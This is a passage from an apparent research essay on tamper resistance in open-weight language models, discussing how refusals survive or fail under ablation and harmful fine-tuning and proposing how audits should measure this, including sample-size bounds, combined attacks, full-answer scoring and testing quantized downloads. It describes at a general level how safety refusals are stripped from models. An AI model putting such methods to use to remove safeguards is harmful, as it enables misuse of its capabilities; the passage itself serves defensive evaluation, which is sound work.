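of the time. If they all refuse the same requests, the figure stays at 20%. Refusals that survive by chance, because a particular edit happened to miss them, therefore offer very little protection. Refusals that survive every edit for a common reason could offer more, and missing knowledge would be more useful still, since switching between versions of the same model wouldn't supply it. Studies seldom report how much the refusals of differently altered versions overlap, although this would be easy to measure.

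Leftover refusals would slow down people without technical skills if they had to decensor models themselves, but they can download a version that someone else has altered thoroughly. 10a Labs found that these copies stay available after the original disappears. How much protection remains therefore depends largely on the most capable person who shares a model.

Tamper resistance can be useful even if removing a model's refusals remains possible. If removal took months of expert effort instead of an hour's work, fewer people would be able to do it, and misuse could be delayed while others prepare for it. But nobody has shown that current defences add that much work for someone who is free to choose the method.

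### What an audit would need

An audit of tamper resistance should start from the requests that would do the most harm, and it needs a lot of them. If a model refuses all n requests in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that it complies with no more than

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

of such requests. For 10 requests that limit is 26%, and for 300 it is 1%. Kimi K2's perfect refusal record on explicit content after Hadetskyi and colleagues' edit rests on at most 16 prompts, so it is compatible with a compliance rate of up to 17%. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles what people would really ask. Yu and colleagues' failures in Italian and colloquial English suggest including several languages and styles.

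The auditors should then try several kinds of tampering, including at least different forms of ablation, harmful fine-tuning, and the two combined. They should adapt each to the model and report the strongest result, along with the data, computing power and skill it took. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main comparison partly because every defence did about equally badly against it. That is reasonable for ranking defences against ablation, but an audit should treat the same finding as the main result, because an attacker will use whichever method works.

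Scoring only the start of each answer would have missed most of the harmful answers in Tian and colleagues' experiment on 110 requests. Auditors need to read or classify complete answers, with separate labels for refusals, deflections, incoherent text and failed attempts to help. They should also compare the automatic judge's labels with human labels on answers from the altered models. When a model tries to help and fails, supplying the missing information would show whether it failed for lack of knowledge. Testing the unaltered model in the same way would show how much of the apparent safety was there before the alteration.

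Tests of tamper resistance should also cover the files people actually download. R1 1776's political refusals returned in its 8-bit version, and rounding the weights could also weaken a defence that depends on small changes to them.

Brugere and colleagues varied the random seeds of both the defences and the attacks, so they needed 33 measurements of harm for each defence on each model, or 1,848 for seven defences on eight models. Their main comparison included no fine-tuning. An audit of one model before release would need far fewer measurements, but it would have to include fine-tuning, which takes more compute per attempt than ablation.

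People other than the defence's developers should do at least part of the audit, and they should be free to change the test. Yu and colleagues compared their method with several others and used three different judges, but it took another team, with other models and other edits, to find the cases where the method made things worse. For an open-weight model, the audit also has to happen before release, because a developer who learns of a weakness afterwards can publish a better version but can't recall the copies people already have.
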